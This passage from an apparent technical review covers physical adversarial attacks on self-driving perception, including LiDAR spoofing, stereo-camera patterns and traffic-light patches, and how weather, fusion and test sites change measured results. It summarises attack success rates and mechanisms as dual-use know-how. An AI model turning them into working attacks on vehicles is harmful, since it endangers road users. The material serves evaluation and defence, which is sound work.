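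The number of false points can also be misleading. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues could arrange false points in a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. The VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. On the newer sensors, the researchers could not predict the laser firing. The 19,182 false points on the Horizon were scattered, so they imitate a car poorly, but they can destroy the outline of a real car.

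These protections do more against appearing attacks than against hiding attacks, because hiding attacks only have to displace or remove real points. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues demonstrated a hiding attack that did not depend on predicting the sensor's timing. In their 2025 study of spoofing at driving speed, Sato and colleagues reported that hiding could work even against pulse fingerprinting. For appearing attacks, Nagata and colleagues recommend sensors with randomised pulses as a defence against the localisation attack they described in 2026.

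A weak attack result may also reflect poor test equipment. An earlier study added fewer than 1,000 false points to a VLP-16 lidar scan outdoors at 10 metres and attributed the low number partly to daylight. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues added 6,514 at the same distance in daylight, and they suspect the earlier laser beam was badly focused. Even with their improved equipment, the position of the false points varied by about 35 centimetres from one frame to the next. At ten frames per second, that error would make a stationary false object appear to move at 3.5 metres per second unless the tracker smoothed it out.

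#### Rejecting implausible returns

Software can also check whether a detected object is physically possible. A car can return very few points if another vehicle blocks most of the laser beams, but not if it is in plain view just ahead. Sun and colleagues noticed that detectors ignored this difference. They developed a check for laser beams that pass through space a solid car would fill. The check cut the average success rate of spoofing from about 80% to 5.5%.

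That figure applies to attacks limited to 200 points, whereas a real car just ahead returns about 2,000. On the VLP-16, attackers can use more than 6,000 points. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues warn that such checks may fail because the false object no longer has to be sparse.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a LiDAR chip designed to reject false returns inside the sensor. For every measurement, the chip sends two pulses with a random time gap and a random strength ratio, and accepts only returns that match both within set tolerances. False pulses may match the gap by chance, but they are much less likely to match the ratio as well.

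In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the check raised the share of measurements that succeeded under attack from 0% to 73%. Without an attack, all measurements succeeded with or without the check. However, Nonaka and colleagues ran the check afterwards on data from two separate scans, so they have not yet shown that it works in real time. They tested only one type of attack, and they note that stopping an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would require a further defence.

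Another approach is to recover real returns from data that the sensor normally discards. For each direction, a LiDAR usually keeps only the strongest peak in the returning light, and under attack that peak is often false. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the complete signal. Several receivers measure at the same moment. The attacker's laser produces the same pulses in all of them, while real reflections differ between receivers, and the model uses this difference to remove the false pulses.

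Yoshida and colleagues' method recovered 92% of the vehicles hidden by an attack in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests, although they had trained it only on synthetic data. The 73% matches Nonaka and colleagues' figure only by coincidence, because theirs counts measurements rather than vehicles. The method needs a sensor that outputs the complete signal, and Yoshida and colleagues worked with a major supplier to build one.

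### What sensor fusion can and cannot block

Sensor fusion can combine raw data from several sensors or merge the objects each sensor detects separately. In either case, an error in one sensor has to outweigh correct data from the others. The error's effect depends on the rule for resolving disagreements between sensors.

Suppose a patch makes the camera miss a car in 90% of frames, while the LiDAR misses it in 2%. If the software keeps any object that either sensor detects, and the misses are independent, it loses the car in 1.8% of frames. If it keeps only objects that both sensors detect, it loses the car in about 90%. The second rule works better against an appearing attack, because the software discards a false object that only one sensor detects, whereas under the first rule it keeps the object. Real systems often weight the sensors by distance or conditions, or leave the weighting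 to a trained model.

The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues includes 59 detection and localisation attacks, but researchers had tested only 4 of them with sensor fusion. Results for the other 55 don't show whether a second sensor would have corrected the error. In the survey's graphs, a patch that hides an object leads to a collision only if the car relies on its camera alone, and hiding an object from the LiDAR causes one only if the LiDAR dominates the combined result.

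Fusion is likely to help when an attack affects only one sensor. An object missing from the LiDAR data may still be visible to the camera, and Zhang and colleagues cite benchmark tests in which fusion made systems more robust to such attacks. For localisation, a car can check its satellite position against inertial sensors and LiDAR, which limits the effect of false satellite signals.

But fusion alone doesn't guarantee that a vehicle will withstand an attack. Zhang and colleagues describe a physical object that both camera and LiDAR failed to detect, and an attack on the LiDAR alone that still determined the combined result. In another study, false satellite signals made a car leave the road despite fusion, because they arrived when the software gave the satellite position more weight than its other sources. Some researchers have proved limits on the errors of particular fusion models, but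 these proofs don't cover fusion in general.

Sun and colleagues found a similar imbalance within a single sensor. Some models combine two representations of the same LiDAR data, a three-dimensional one and the view from the sensor, which shows which objects block others. These models relied mostly on the three-dimensional data, so they remained vulnerable to spoofing. A redesign that made better use of the sensor's view reduced the average success rate of spoofing to 2.3%.

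Sensors can also fail together for ordinary reasons such as fog, and the 1.8% in the example above would then be too low.

### When processing is the weakness

Most of the steps described so far tend to weaken an attack. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, a study from September 2026, found a case in which a camera's processing is itself the weakness. They studied stereo cameras, which estimate distance by finding the same point in images from two lenses side by side:

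distance = focal length × spacing between the lenses ÷ shift between the images

Small matching errors can cause large errors in distance. In a stereo camera with lenses 12 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 20 metres away shifts by six pixels between the two images. If the software measures five pixels instead, it places the car at 24 metres.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues found that certain visual patterns on a real obstacle led stereo-camera software to match the wrong points between the two images. They traced this weakness to the way the cameras sample pixels and to the calibration that aligns the images. The team tested two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435, along with two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models and a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR. On the ZED2, an obstacle could appear up to 20 metres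 farther away or 12 metres closer than it was.

In a real driving test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving program. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also showed the attack working at up to 40 km/h, but only in the CARLA simulator. A car at that speed covers about 5.6 metres in half a second and needs about ten metres to stop when it brakes hard. If an obstacle 20 metres ahead appeared 12 metres closer, it would seem to be 8 metres away, within that stopping distance. Making an obstacle appear farther away could be more dangerous, since the car might brake too late, but the braking result is for obstacles that appear closer.

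A simulation that gives the driving software perfect distances would miss this weakness, and one that leaves out the camera's sampling and calibration might miss it too. Existing defences did not work, so the researchers developed one that uses the similarity scores from the matching process to detect and suppress false distances. The University of Florida (2026) reported in March that Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, and her group had already found three related weaknesses in how thermal cameras process images.

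Rampazzi also points out in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that ordinary objects sometimes cause the same stereo errors without an attacker. A benign control for a stereo camera should therefore include everyday roadside objects, with their true distances measured separately.

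## Weather, light and changes in the scene

Fog, rain and glare make detectors miss ordinary stop signs as well as patched ones. If a patched sign goes undetected more often on a wet day than on a dry one, the rain may have helped the attack or made every sign harder to detect. A tester can separate these effects only by running the benign control, the same test with a normal sign, in each condition.

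### Measuring all four combinations

Suppose a tester measures how often a detector finds a normal sign and an altered one, in both clear and bad weather. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Weather | Normal sign found | Altered sign found | Attack's added effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 98% | 40% | 58 points |
| Bad | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

The attack's added effect shrinks from 58 to 40 points in bad weather because the attack can only remove detections that the weather has left. The vehicle is still less safe in bad weather with either sign. The attack is about as strong as before, since it removes 58 of 98 detections (59%) in clear weather and 40 of 70 (57%) in bad weather.

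A tester needs all four detection rates. Without the rate for the normal sign in bad weather, a tester might compare 30% with 98% and attribute the whole 68-point loss to the attack, although the weather alone accounts for 28 points. Someone who tested only the altered sign would see its detection rate fall from 40% to 30% and might conclude that bad weather strengthens the attack. Without the rate for the altered sign in clear weather, a tester couldn't tell whether the 40-point drop the attack causes in bad weather is larger or smaller than the drop it causes in clear weather. Without the rate for the normal sign in clear weather, the 70% measured in bad weather could be how well the detector works in any weather.

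In real measurements, changing conditions can make an attack stronger or weaker. *RAUCA* (2024) compared five camouflage patterns for hiding cars from the YOLOv3 detector, using photographs taken at different times of day and in fog from a smoke machine. The scores are average precision, which accounts for both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector. The last two columns show the normal car's score minus each pattern's score in the same condition.

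| Car | Score at noon | Score in fog | Added effect at noon | Added effect in fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.81 | 0.72 | – | – |
| DAS pattern | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| FCA pattern | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DTA pattern | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| ACTIVE pattern | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| RAUCA pattern | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Fog slightly reduced the RAUCA pattern's added effect. The detector's score for the car with the pattern was lower in fog than at noon, but its score for the normal car fell by more. Fog clearly increased the effect of only one pattern, DTA. These numbers are rough, since in fog the detector scored better on the car with the DAS pattern than on the normal car. The researchers found it hard to keep the fog equally dense, so some cars may have been easier to see than others.

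Different kinds of bad weather can also have opposite effects on the same pattern. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested clothing patterns in simulation and included a normal pedestrian for comparison in each weather setting. With one pattern, the miss rate in sunshine rose from 6% to 35%, an increase of 29 points. The increase was 36 points at night and 43 in fog, but only 21 in heavy rain. The simulated camera looked steeply down from a fixed position 8 to 12 metres away, so these figures can't be applied directly to a car.

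Many published success rates leave out the benign control. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALLUDE* that the frame-level success rate of a hiding attack assumes the detector would otherwise have found the object every time. They sampled 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method in a simulator. In 14 of them, the detector missed the object even without an attack, and the frame-level rate would count all 14 as successes for the attacker.

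### How each condition acts on the sign and the camera

| Condition | Possible effect on an attack | How to vary it | What to record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun angle | Glare hides the pattern, or reflections change its colours | Drive at different times and in opposite directions | Time, place, direction, light level at the sign |
| Darkness | Noise increases, and headlights may light the print differently from a real sign | Test after dark with each headlight setting | Light level, headlights, camera exposure |
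| Rain | Drops and streaks blur the pattern, and the car needs longer to stop | Use sprinklers or wait for rain | Rainfall per hour, drops on the lens, measured braking rate |
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Use a fog machine or wait for fog | Visibility in metres, before and after each run |
| Shadow | Part of the pattern darkens, or a new edge appears | Shade the sign with a board | A photograph of the sign in every run |
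| Background | Similar colours or shapes make the sign harder to find | Move the sign to several sites | The site and the full video |
| Other traffic | Vehicles block the view or change the ego vehicle's speed | Script the other vehicles | Their positions and how long they block the sign |

Fog is the easiest of these to calculate. A simple model gives the contrast that remains at distance *d* as

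*C* = *C*₀ × e^(−3*d* ÷ *V*)

where *C*₀ is the contrast without fog and *V* is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. If the visibility is 100 metres, a sign keeps 74% of its contrast at 10 metres, 55% at 20 metres and 26% at 45 metres. Fog therefore does most of its damage at long range, where the detector would normally first find the sign.

Rain shortens the useful part of the approach at the end nearest the sign, because a car must start braking sooner on a wet road and so has to detect the sign from further away. If fog delays the first detection of a normal sign until the car is 25 metres away, and the wet road raises the braking distance to 37 metres, the car will cross the stop line even without an attack.

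Shadows can move during a test session. The sun moves by up to 15° an hour, so the edge of a shadow cast by a branch two metres from a sign can move by about half a metre in an hour, most of the width of a stop sign. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) used a piece of cardboard to shade a speed-limit sign outdoors. A classifier consistently misread the sign as the camera approached, although the researchers had marked the sign's position by hand in each frame. Trees and lamp posts cast shadows too, so the benign control should include a normal sign with an ordinary shadow on it.

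*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) tested posters laid on the road and found that lighting, printed colour and reflectivity largely determined whether the attack worked. Posters that resembled the road surface needed accurate colours, while brightly coloured ones allowed more variation. The researchers did not test in rain or at night but expected both types to perform poorly in those conditions. They noted that detectors already struggle to find real vehicles at night, which is another reason to measure detection without the attack.

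In simulation, the pattern has to be added to the scene before the simulator calculates the lighting. Phute and colleagues found that many earlier tests instead pasted the pattern onto finished images. A pasted pattern doesn't pick up the scene's shadows or colours, and small errors in placing it can change its appearance from one frame to the next. Simulator settings are also hard to match to real weather. For example, a fog density of 67% in CARLA has no direct equivalent in metres of visibility.

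### Altered signs in simulated glare and fog

A US National Institute of Standards and Technology study, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, February 2026), used the CARLA simulator to cover far more conditions than anyone could test on a road. A simulated car approached a stop sign at a constant 30 mph under three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction. Combining these 243 settings with four views of the sign, one clear and three obstructed to different degrees, gave 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and added altered signs, trees, poles and other obstacles.

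Five detectors processed the images, and the researchers averaged their confidence that a stop sign was present, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The system met their criterion if the average reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and then stayed there. They calculated the stopping distance as

*sr* ÷ 3.6 + *s*² ÷ 250*f*

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyres and road. With a reaction time of one second, a car at 30 mph needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt.

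With a normal sign in clear weather, the average passed 0.75 well before the deadline and kept rising. The next table shows results for some difficult cases. The altered sign differed from the normal one in contrast, texture and colour.

| Sign | Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally reached 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered | Clear, high sun | 0.40 | about 8 m |
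| Altered | Clear, sun low and straight ahead | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered | Dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Clear, daytime | about 0 | just under 14 m |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Heavy rain, daytime | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Cloud, rain and fog at night | about 0 | 11–12 m |

The altered sign disrupted detection even in perfect weather. Average confidence was 0.65 when the car was more than 34 metres away, dropped to 0.15 at about 32 metres, and then fluctuated until the car was very close. A tracker might have retained the sign through some of these drops, but the study did not use one.

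Glare made little difference to the two values in the table. The glare setting is also hard to interpret because it places the sun 10° below the horizon, an angle that Vassilev and colleagues describe elsewhere as night.

In fog and low light, the detectors' confidence in the altered sign was almost zero at the deadline. The case studies include no normal sign in the same conditions, so it is unclear how much the alteration contributed. If a normal sign would also have scored 0.02, the alteration had no effect. In the first set of scenarios, YOLOv8's confidence in a fully visible sign fell steadily as fog increased, which suggests that fog alone has a large effect.

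The ambulance cases come closer to a complete comparison. In clear weather, the parked ambulance alone kept confidence near zero until well after the deadline. Adding cloud, rain, fog and darkness delayed detection by only about two more metres, so the ambulance caused most of the failure in the worst weather.

Vassilev and colleagues picked these cases because they show strong effects. Many of the other scenarios met the criterion, but the study gives no overall pass rate. An average over five detectors doesn't describe any particular car, since an average of 0.40 could come from two detectors with full confidence scores and three that found nothing.

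The criterion is too lenient in rain. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that the same car needs 50.7 metres to stop on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, but in all scenarios they only require the detector to find the sign by the time the car is 25.55 metres away. A detector that passed in the rain might therefore have found the sign too late for the car to stop.

They also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 metres, and their average confidence reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. At 10 mph, average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign, then recovered just before the car had to brake. These runs confirm that confidence can drop suddenly on a real road, but they did not test different weather conditions. CARLA's weather effects are simplified,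 and its cameras produce sharper images at speed than real ones do.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten levels of the same five weather settings would give 100,000 combinations instead of 243. Phute and colleagues instead sampled 100 of 5,400 possible combinations so that each setting appeared about equally often. This sample is enough to estimate fog's average effect, but not to find out whether fog affects one detector more than another.

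### A vehicle-hijacking attack in 14 weather conditions

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, February 2026) tested an attack in CARLA in which a car ahead displays patterns that lead the ego vehicle off its planned route. The study measured what share of the attacker's route, by length, the ego vehicle followed. It also tested 14 combinations of sun height, cloud, rainfall and water on the road, all on one randomly chosen route.

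The ego vehicle followed the whole route in 11 of the weather and light conditions. The attack failed in heavy rain at noon and at sunset, and under a cloudy sky at sunset. Based on the camera images, Sun, Li and colleagues say that the rain blurred the camera's view of the pattern, and that at cloudy sunset the low sun reflected off the lead car and changed the pattern's colours. The second explanation is somewhat surprising, because clouds usually weaken direct sunlight. Repeating the run with reflections switched off would have tested it.

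An attack can fail in heavy rain even when the ego vehicle is driving unsafely, because rain that blurs a pattern on the car ahead can also blur a pedestrian or a red light. The weather results include no matching runs without the attack, so they don't show how well the same vehicle drives in the same rain when it isn't attacked. The tests also used a single route, so chance could explain one or two of the failed attacks.

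Traffic density made no measurable difference. The ego vehicle followed the whole route in light, medium and heavy traffic, with gaps of 25, 15 and 10 metres between vehicles. The paper gives heavy traffic as four vehicles per lane in one place and eight in another, so the number of vehicles is unclear. Because the score was already 100% in light traffic, the test could not have detected an increase in the attack's effect.

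### Outdoor tests under different skies

Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, tested a printed patch outdoors with a research car driving itself. They placed the patch below a traffic light at a test site in Karlsruhe, Germany, to make the car's software read red as green. Under a bright, clear sky, the patch only slightly reduced the software's confidence and never changed the reported colour. Under an overcast sky, the reported colour sometimes changed, but inconsistently.

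The paper doesn't explain why its results differed between cloudy and sunny skies. Clouds light a print evenly, while direct sun can wash out its colours or cast a shadow on it. The camera's exposure also changes with the sky, which could contribute to the difference. The paper gives no light measurements or success rates for either condition, so another team would find the result hard to reproduce.

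In the successful runs, the attack's effect on driving varied with distance. At medium distances, the car kept its speed despite the red light. Closer than seven metres, the reported colour sometimes flickered, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking fully. Within two metres, it always recognised the red light but stopped beyond the stop line. At junctions with several traffic lights for the same lane, a patch on one of them had no effect because the software relied on the others.

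There is less evidence from other outdoor tests. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) found that patches developed indoors still worked outside at various times of day, though less well in very harsh light. Researchers mostly simulate seasonal changes. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), for example, imitated autumn by shifting the colours of aerial images, which does not reproduce the loss of leaves or the lower sun.

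Outdoor conditions can also change between an attacked run and its control. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) filmed a pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 km/h, once with a blank sheet of paper and once with a printed patch. The researchers used the same car, camera and pedestrian, but acknowledged that the background, weather and light might have differed. Alternating control and attacked runs, instead of doing all the controls first, reduces this problem.

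### How poor visibility affects a model's plan and its explanation

Alpamayo R1 is a vision-language-action model that plans a path and gives a written reason for it. Besides the noise test, Priyadershi and Frtunikj's *Lost in Fog* tests the model on images altered to imitate darkness, excess brightness and fog, again without an attacker.

On clear images, the planned path was 2.00 metres on average from the path actually driven.

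| Condition | Average distance from the driven path | Scenes in which the explanation changed | Scenes in which the path shifted by more than 5 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness cut to 40% | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Brightness raised to 160% | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Light fog (visibility about 500 m) | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Dense fog (visibility about 100 m) | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |

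The averages in the first column hardly changed, although in half the scenes darkness shifted the path by more than five metres, combined over all its points as in the noise test. The average error can stay the same because a shifted path may end up closer to the driven one as easily as further from it. A control recorded at midday would therefore be of little use for an attack test at dusk.

A changed explanation was a good sign that the path had changed too. Across all eight disturbances, including noise, the combined shift averaged 21.8 metres (about 2.7 per point) when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres (about 0.5 per point) when it stayed the same. In one scene with heavy noise, the model switched from keeping its distance behind a vehicle to continuing in its lane, with the explanation that nothing needed attention. The wording of both explanations was equally confident.

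Priyadershi and Frtunikj checked whether changes in explanations could serve as an alarm. In light fog, the alarm caught 77% of the shifts above five metres and went off in 4% of the other scenes. In dense fog, it caught 60%, with false alarms in 10%. But this method compares each degraded image with a clear copy of the same scene, which a car in fog doesn't have. They suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but have not tested this.

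Cleaning up the images with six standard filters brought no statistically significant improvement on average. The filters reduced the largest shifts but made small ones worse, so a filter added to protect against attacks could harm ordinary driving.

This study simulated darkness only by changing pixel values. A real camera at night would also produce more noise, and headlights would light some parts of the scene much more than others. The model's error grew most in scenes with a stop signal or a vehicle ahead, where a real night test would be most useful.

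### People who move through the scene

The movement of people in a scene can change an attack's outcome even when the weather stays constant. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested an appearing attack in CARLA, using clothing with a pattern that a detector can mistake for a stop sign. The car did not stop in any of ten runs with one pedestrian, nor did it stop for two pedestrians standing still. When two pedestrians walked alongside the car, it came to a full stop in up to 50% of runs.

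The walking pedestrians stayed in the camera's view longer, so the false detections lasted long enough to affect the car's driving. A test with stationary pedestrians would have missed this. For each run, the tester should log the position and speed of everyone near the road and how long the pattern stayed in view. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues collected the images for their pattern only in the simulator's clear noon setting, so the pattern's effect in rain or at dusk would need a separate test.

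## Choosing a test site: simulator, small vehicle, closed track or production car

Each test site offers a different mix of control and realism. In the CARLA simulator, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues could repeatedly send two pedestrians out beside a moving car without risk to anyone. The same test on a road would need volunteers, a closed street and a driver ready to brake, but it would also use a real camera and real cloth.

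| Site | What the tester controls | What the test leaves out | Cost | Risk to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator | Almost everything, including exact repeats | Real prints, light and cameras | Free software and a powerful computer | None |
| Filmed signs in a simulated drive | Speed, braking and driving software | The order of the detector's misses | The above, plus prints and a camera | Low |
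| Small vehicle | Track, indoor light and software | Road speeds, a car's weight and usually sensor fusion | Low | Low |
| Closed track | Speed, signs and other traffic | Ordinary traffic and weather on demand | A vehicle, a driver and use of the track | High at road speeds |
| Production car | Signs, speed and place | The detector's output and the reasons for a result | A borrowed or rented car | Depends on the place |

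The last two rows can overlap, because testers can run a production car on a closed track. The choice depends on what the tester wants to know. A simulator can show whether a planner brakes in time after a late detection. The tester needs the car's own camera to find out whether a printed colour is preserved in its images, and only a test of the car model on sale can show whether that car misses the sign.

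### Simulators and the platforms built on them

Hu and colleagues built PASS so that different teams could test attacks under the same conditions. It has five parts:

- the driving software
- a simulated vehicle and its surroundings
- a bridge that carries sensor data to the software and commands back to the vehicle
- plug-ins for attacks and defences
- a library of measures, from frame-level success rates to collisions and delays

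A plug-in can place a pattern in the simulated street, alter sensor data on the bridge or replace a model inside the driving software. Because the parts are separate, a tester can keep the scene and the attack fixed and change only the tracker. The prototype came with 45 stop-sign scenarios, almost 1,000 traffic-light scenarios and three versions of the driving software, which differed in their use of maps and sensor fusion.

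More than 100 teams used PASS in two hacking competitions in 2020 and 2021. In one competition's truck challenge, a few patches hid the truck long enough to make the car hit it.

PASS depends on LG's SVL simulator, which LG stopped developing on 1 January 2022, almost four months before the PASS paper appeared. LG announced that it would release no new versions or bug fixes that year. In a statement recorded by the Autoware Foundation (2022), which coordinates work on the Autoware driving software, LG said that its engineers had moved to areas of more strategic importance to the company.

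SVL also needs an online service for its maps and vehicles, and LG promised to run this service only until the end of June 2022. *SORA SVL*, a community project, began work on a replacement that runs on the user's own computer. Repeating a test from PASS, or the 2023 stop-sign test, which also used SVL, therefore requires a workaround or rebuilding the scenario in another simulator. A different simulator draws the sign differently, so the tester should first repeat the benign control and one attack with a known result.

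In April 2026, the newest version on CARLA's news page was 0.9.16, from September 2025. The page also lists version 0.10.0, which came out earlier, in December 2024, because the project has two lines of releases. They use different generations of Unreal Engine, the software that draws the scene. According to *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024), the newer engine makes the simulated camera images much more realistic. A tester should report the exact version, since a change in how the simulator draws light could alter an attack's success rate.

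*CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) describes a new option that uses an NVIDIA model to restyle the simulator's images from a text prompt, for example to change the weather. This could be an easy way to vary ordinary scenes. It is riskier in a patch test, because the model may redraw the patch along with the street.

*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MetAdv, a platform that connects the CARLA 0.9.15 simulator to physical vehicles. A tester can start with software alone, then add the vehicle's computer and finally connect a whole vehicle. It supports two small laboratory vehicles and production cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed, and includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks.

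MetAdv draws attack patterns on vehicles with one program and the background with another. If the two programs render light differently, the pattern may not match the scene. Phute and colleagues found this problem in tests with pasted patterns.

The platform can also record a driver's brain activity, eye movements and every takeover. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing how often people take over to measure the driving software's robustness. But takeovers also depend on the driver. In the Avara experiment, more participants took control once they had heard about adversarial attacks and knew the course.

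The MetAdv paper describes a demonstration in three pages and reports no attack success rates, so it provides no evidence of how closely simulator results match those from the connected cars.

### Filming real signs for a simulated drive

In their 2023 stop-sign test, Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed real printed signs to measure how often the detector missed them, then applied those miss rates in a simulated drive. They made a separate phone recording for each of nine distance ranges, eight of them five metres long and the nearest one metre long, and based every rate on at least 400 frames. In the simulator, they took the sign's true position from the software, as if a perfect detector had found it, and randomly deleted detections at the measured rates before they reached the tracker.

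The method accounts for the losses from printing, daylight and a real lens, and still shows whether the car stops. Nobody has to drive towards a junction with a hidden stop sign. The tester can also reuse the footage with a different speed, tracker or braking rate.

But the film came from a phone, not from a car's camera. The remaining detections are also too accurate, because the simulator places each box exactly. A real detector's boxes shift from frame to frame, and Jia and colleagues found that displaced boxes in two or three frames could be enough to mislead a tracker.

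#### Do frames fail independently?

The random deletion assumes that a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. That is doubtful for consecutive images of the same sign, taken less than a metre apart in the same light. For a detector that misses the sign in 60% of frames, the next table shows how much the result for ten given frames depends on the order of the misses.

| How misses occur | Chance that all ten frames fail | Average length of a series of misses |
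| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 0.6% | 2.5 frames |
| In clusters, with a 90% chance that another miss follows each miss | 23% | 10 frames |
| Fully correlated, so that all ten frames succeed or fail together | 60% | At least the whole stretch |

The first chance is 0.6¹⁰. The second is 0.6 × 0.9⁹, because the first frame fails 60% of the time and each of the other nine then has a 90% chance of failing. All three rows have the same frame-level success rate, but a tracker that deletes an object after ten missed frames would rarely lose the sign in the first case and often lose it in the third.

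This assumption makes hiding attacks look weaker than they may be. It gives a chance of less than one in ten million that YOLO v3 would miss an altered sign in all seven frames between 20 and 15 metres. If the misses are fully correlated, the chance is 9.6%, the same as the miss rate for a single frame. The true figure must lie between these two, but the published rates don't show where.

A tester can check this with the original film. If misses are independent and the miss rate is 60%, a run of misses should last 2.5 frames on average. A much longer average means misses come in clusters. The tester can then replay the recorded detections and misses in their original order instead of drawing them at random. Replaying them takes several continuous recordings of the whole approach, because a single recording contains only one pattern of clusters.

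### Small vehicles

A small robot car has a real camera, computer and motors, so delays and dropped frames affect its steering as they would in a larger vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* used two such cars, the Waveshare JetRacer and the Yahboom X3. The JetRacer steers like an ordinary car, while the X3 has wheels that also let it move sideways. The published measurements come from the X3, which has the faster computer.

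A camera takes 30 images per second, and a neural network picks a target point on the track in each one. A simple controller then steers towards that point. The vehicle drove at 1 to 2 metres per second (2 to 4 mph) in artificial light that the researchers kept within 5% of a set level.

Each run lasted 13 seconds, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. The researchers made ten runs for every type of attack and ten with no attack. They also ran sham attacks, going through the whole procedure without changing anything. These are a good control because the extra software alone could affect the vehicle.

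The table shows how far the steering command differed from its average without an attack, and how much the frame rate fell.

| Disturbance | Average steering deviation | Fall in frame rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.018 | – |
| Changed target point after the network | 0.723 | 0.3% |
| Altered camera image, repeated calculation (PGD) | 0.419 | 68.5% |
| Artificial road image | 0.342 | 0.8% |
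| Lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 | None |
| Altered camera image, single calculation (FGSM) | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| Added image noise | 0.196 | 1.2% |
| Dropped frames | 0.083 | 74.8% |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 | 75.4% |

PGD's altered images misled the network, but the attack also ran on the vehicle's own computer and slowed it so much that the controller had to use old images. In the last two rows, delaying or dropping frames reduced the frame rate even more than PGD did but hardly changed the steering, so most of the 0.419 probably came from the altered images. A simulator that pauses while the computer finishes each frame would not have shown the slowdown.

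The researchers conclude that each type of attack produces a recognisable combination of steering error, computing load and frame rate, which a monitoring program could use to identify it, but they didn't test such a program. Some measurements also varied widely. The changed target point had a standard deviation of 0.708, almost as large as its average, which fits poorly with the study's description of a steady steering bias.

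Most of these attacks assume that someone has already broken into the vehicle's software. Only the projected lane lines reached the camera from outside, and a projector that works under controlled indoor light may be too faint in daylight. The study also didn't measure the vehicle's path, so the steering deviation of 0.274 shows that the command changed, but not whether the vehicle left its lane.

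Speed is the hardest thing to scale up. Braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second stops within 33 centimetres, while a car at 30 mph takes 15 metres. Small vehicles are therefore good for finding software faults and timing problems before a full-size test, but they are little help in predicting whether a car would stop at the line. Above 3 metres per second, the small vehicles' normal steering became so unsteady that the attacks' effects were harder to see.

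### A full-size car without control of its own steering

A real car can supply live data to the software under test without being steered by it. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this with an Audi Q8 that carried a LiDAR, six cameras and precise positioning equipment. At three road crossings, Autoware turned the sensor data into 97 numbers describing the car's motion, its lane and the ten nearest road users. Three models used these numbers to predict the car's path over the next 20 time steps.

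Without an attack, the predicted end point was less than 0.1 metres from the car's actual position. When Mohan and colleagues altered the 97 numbers slightly, the error rose to about 2 to 3 metres with a simple attack and 5 to 8 metres with a stronger one. The three models were almost equally accurate without an attack, but none was consistently the most robust under attack.

Although the test used a real car, it was open-loop because the predictions never reached the controls. It shows that very accurate models can fail badly on live data, but it cannot show whether the car would have moved eight metres off course. A controller might have rejected the path, or a later prediction might have corrected it.

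The attack also changed the numbers directly rather than acting on the sensors. Each number could change by up to 0.05, whatever its unit. For the distance to another car, that is five centimetres. If lane curvature is measured in the usual unit of one divided by metres, the same change can turn a straight road into a bend with a 20-metre radius. No one has shown that a patch or a false LiDAR signal could produce the same combination of changes. For questions about braking or lane-keeping, a closed-loop simulation would provide better evidence than this kind of test on a full-size car.

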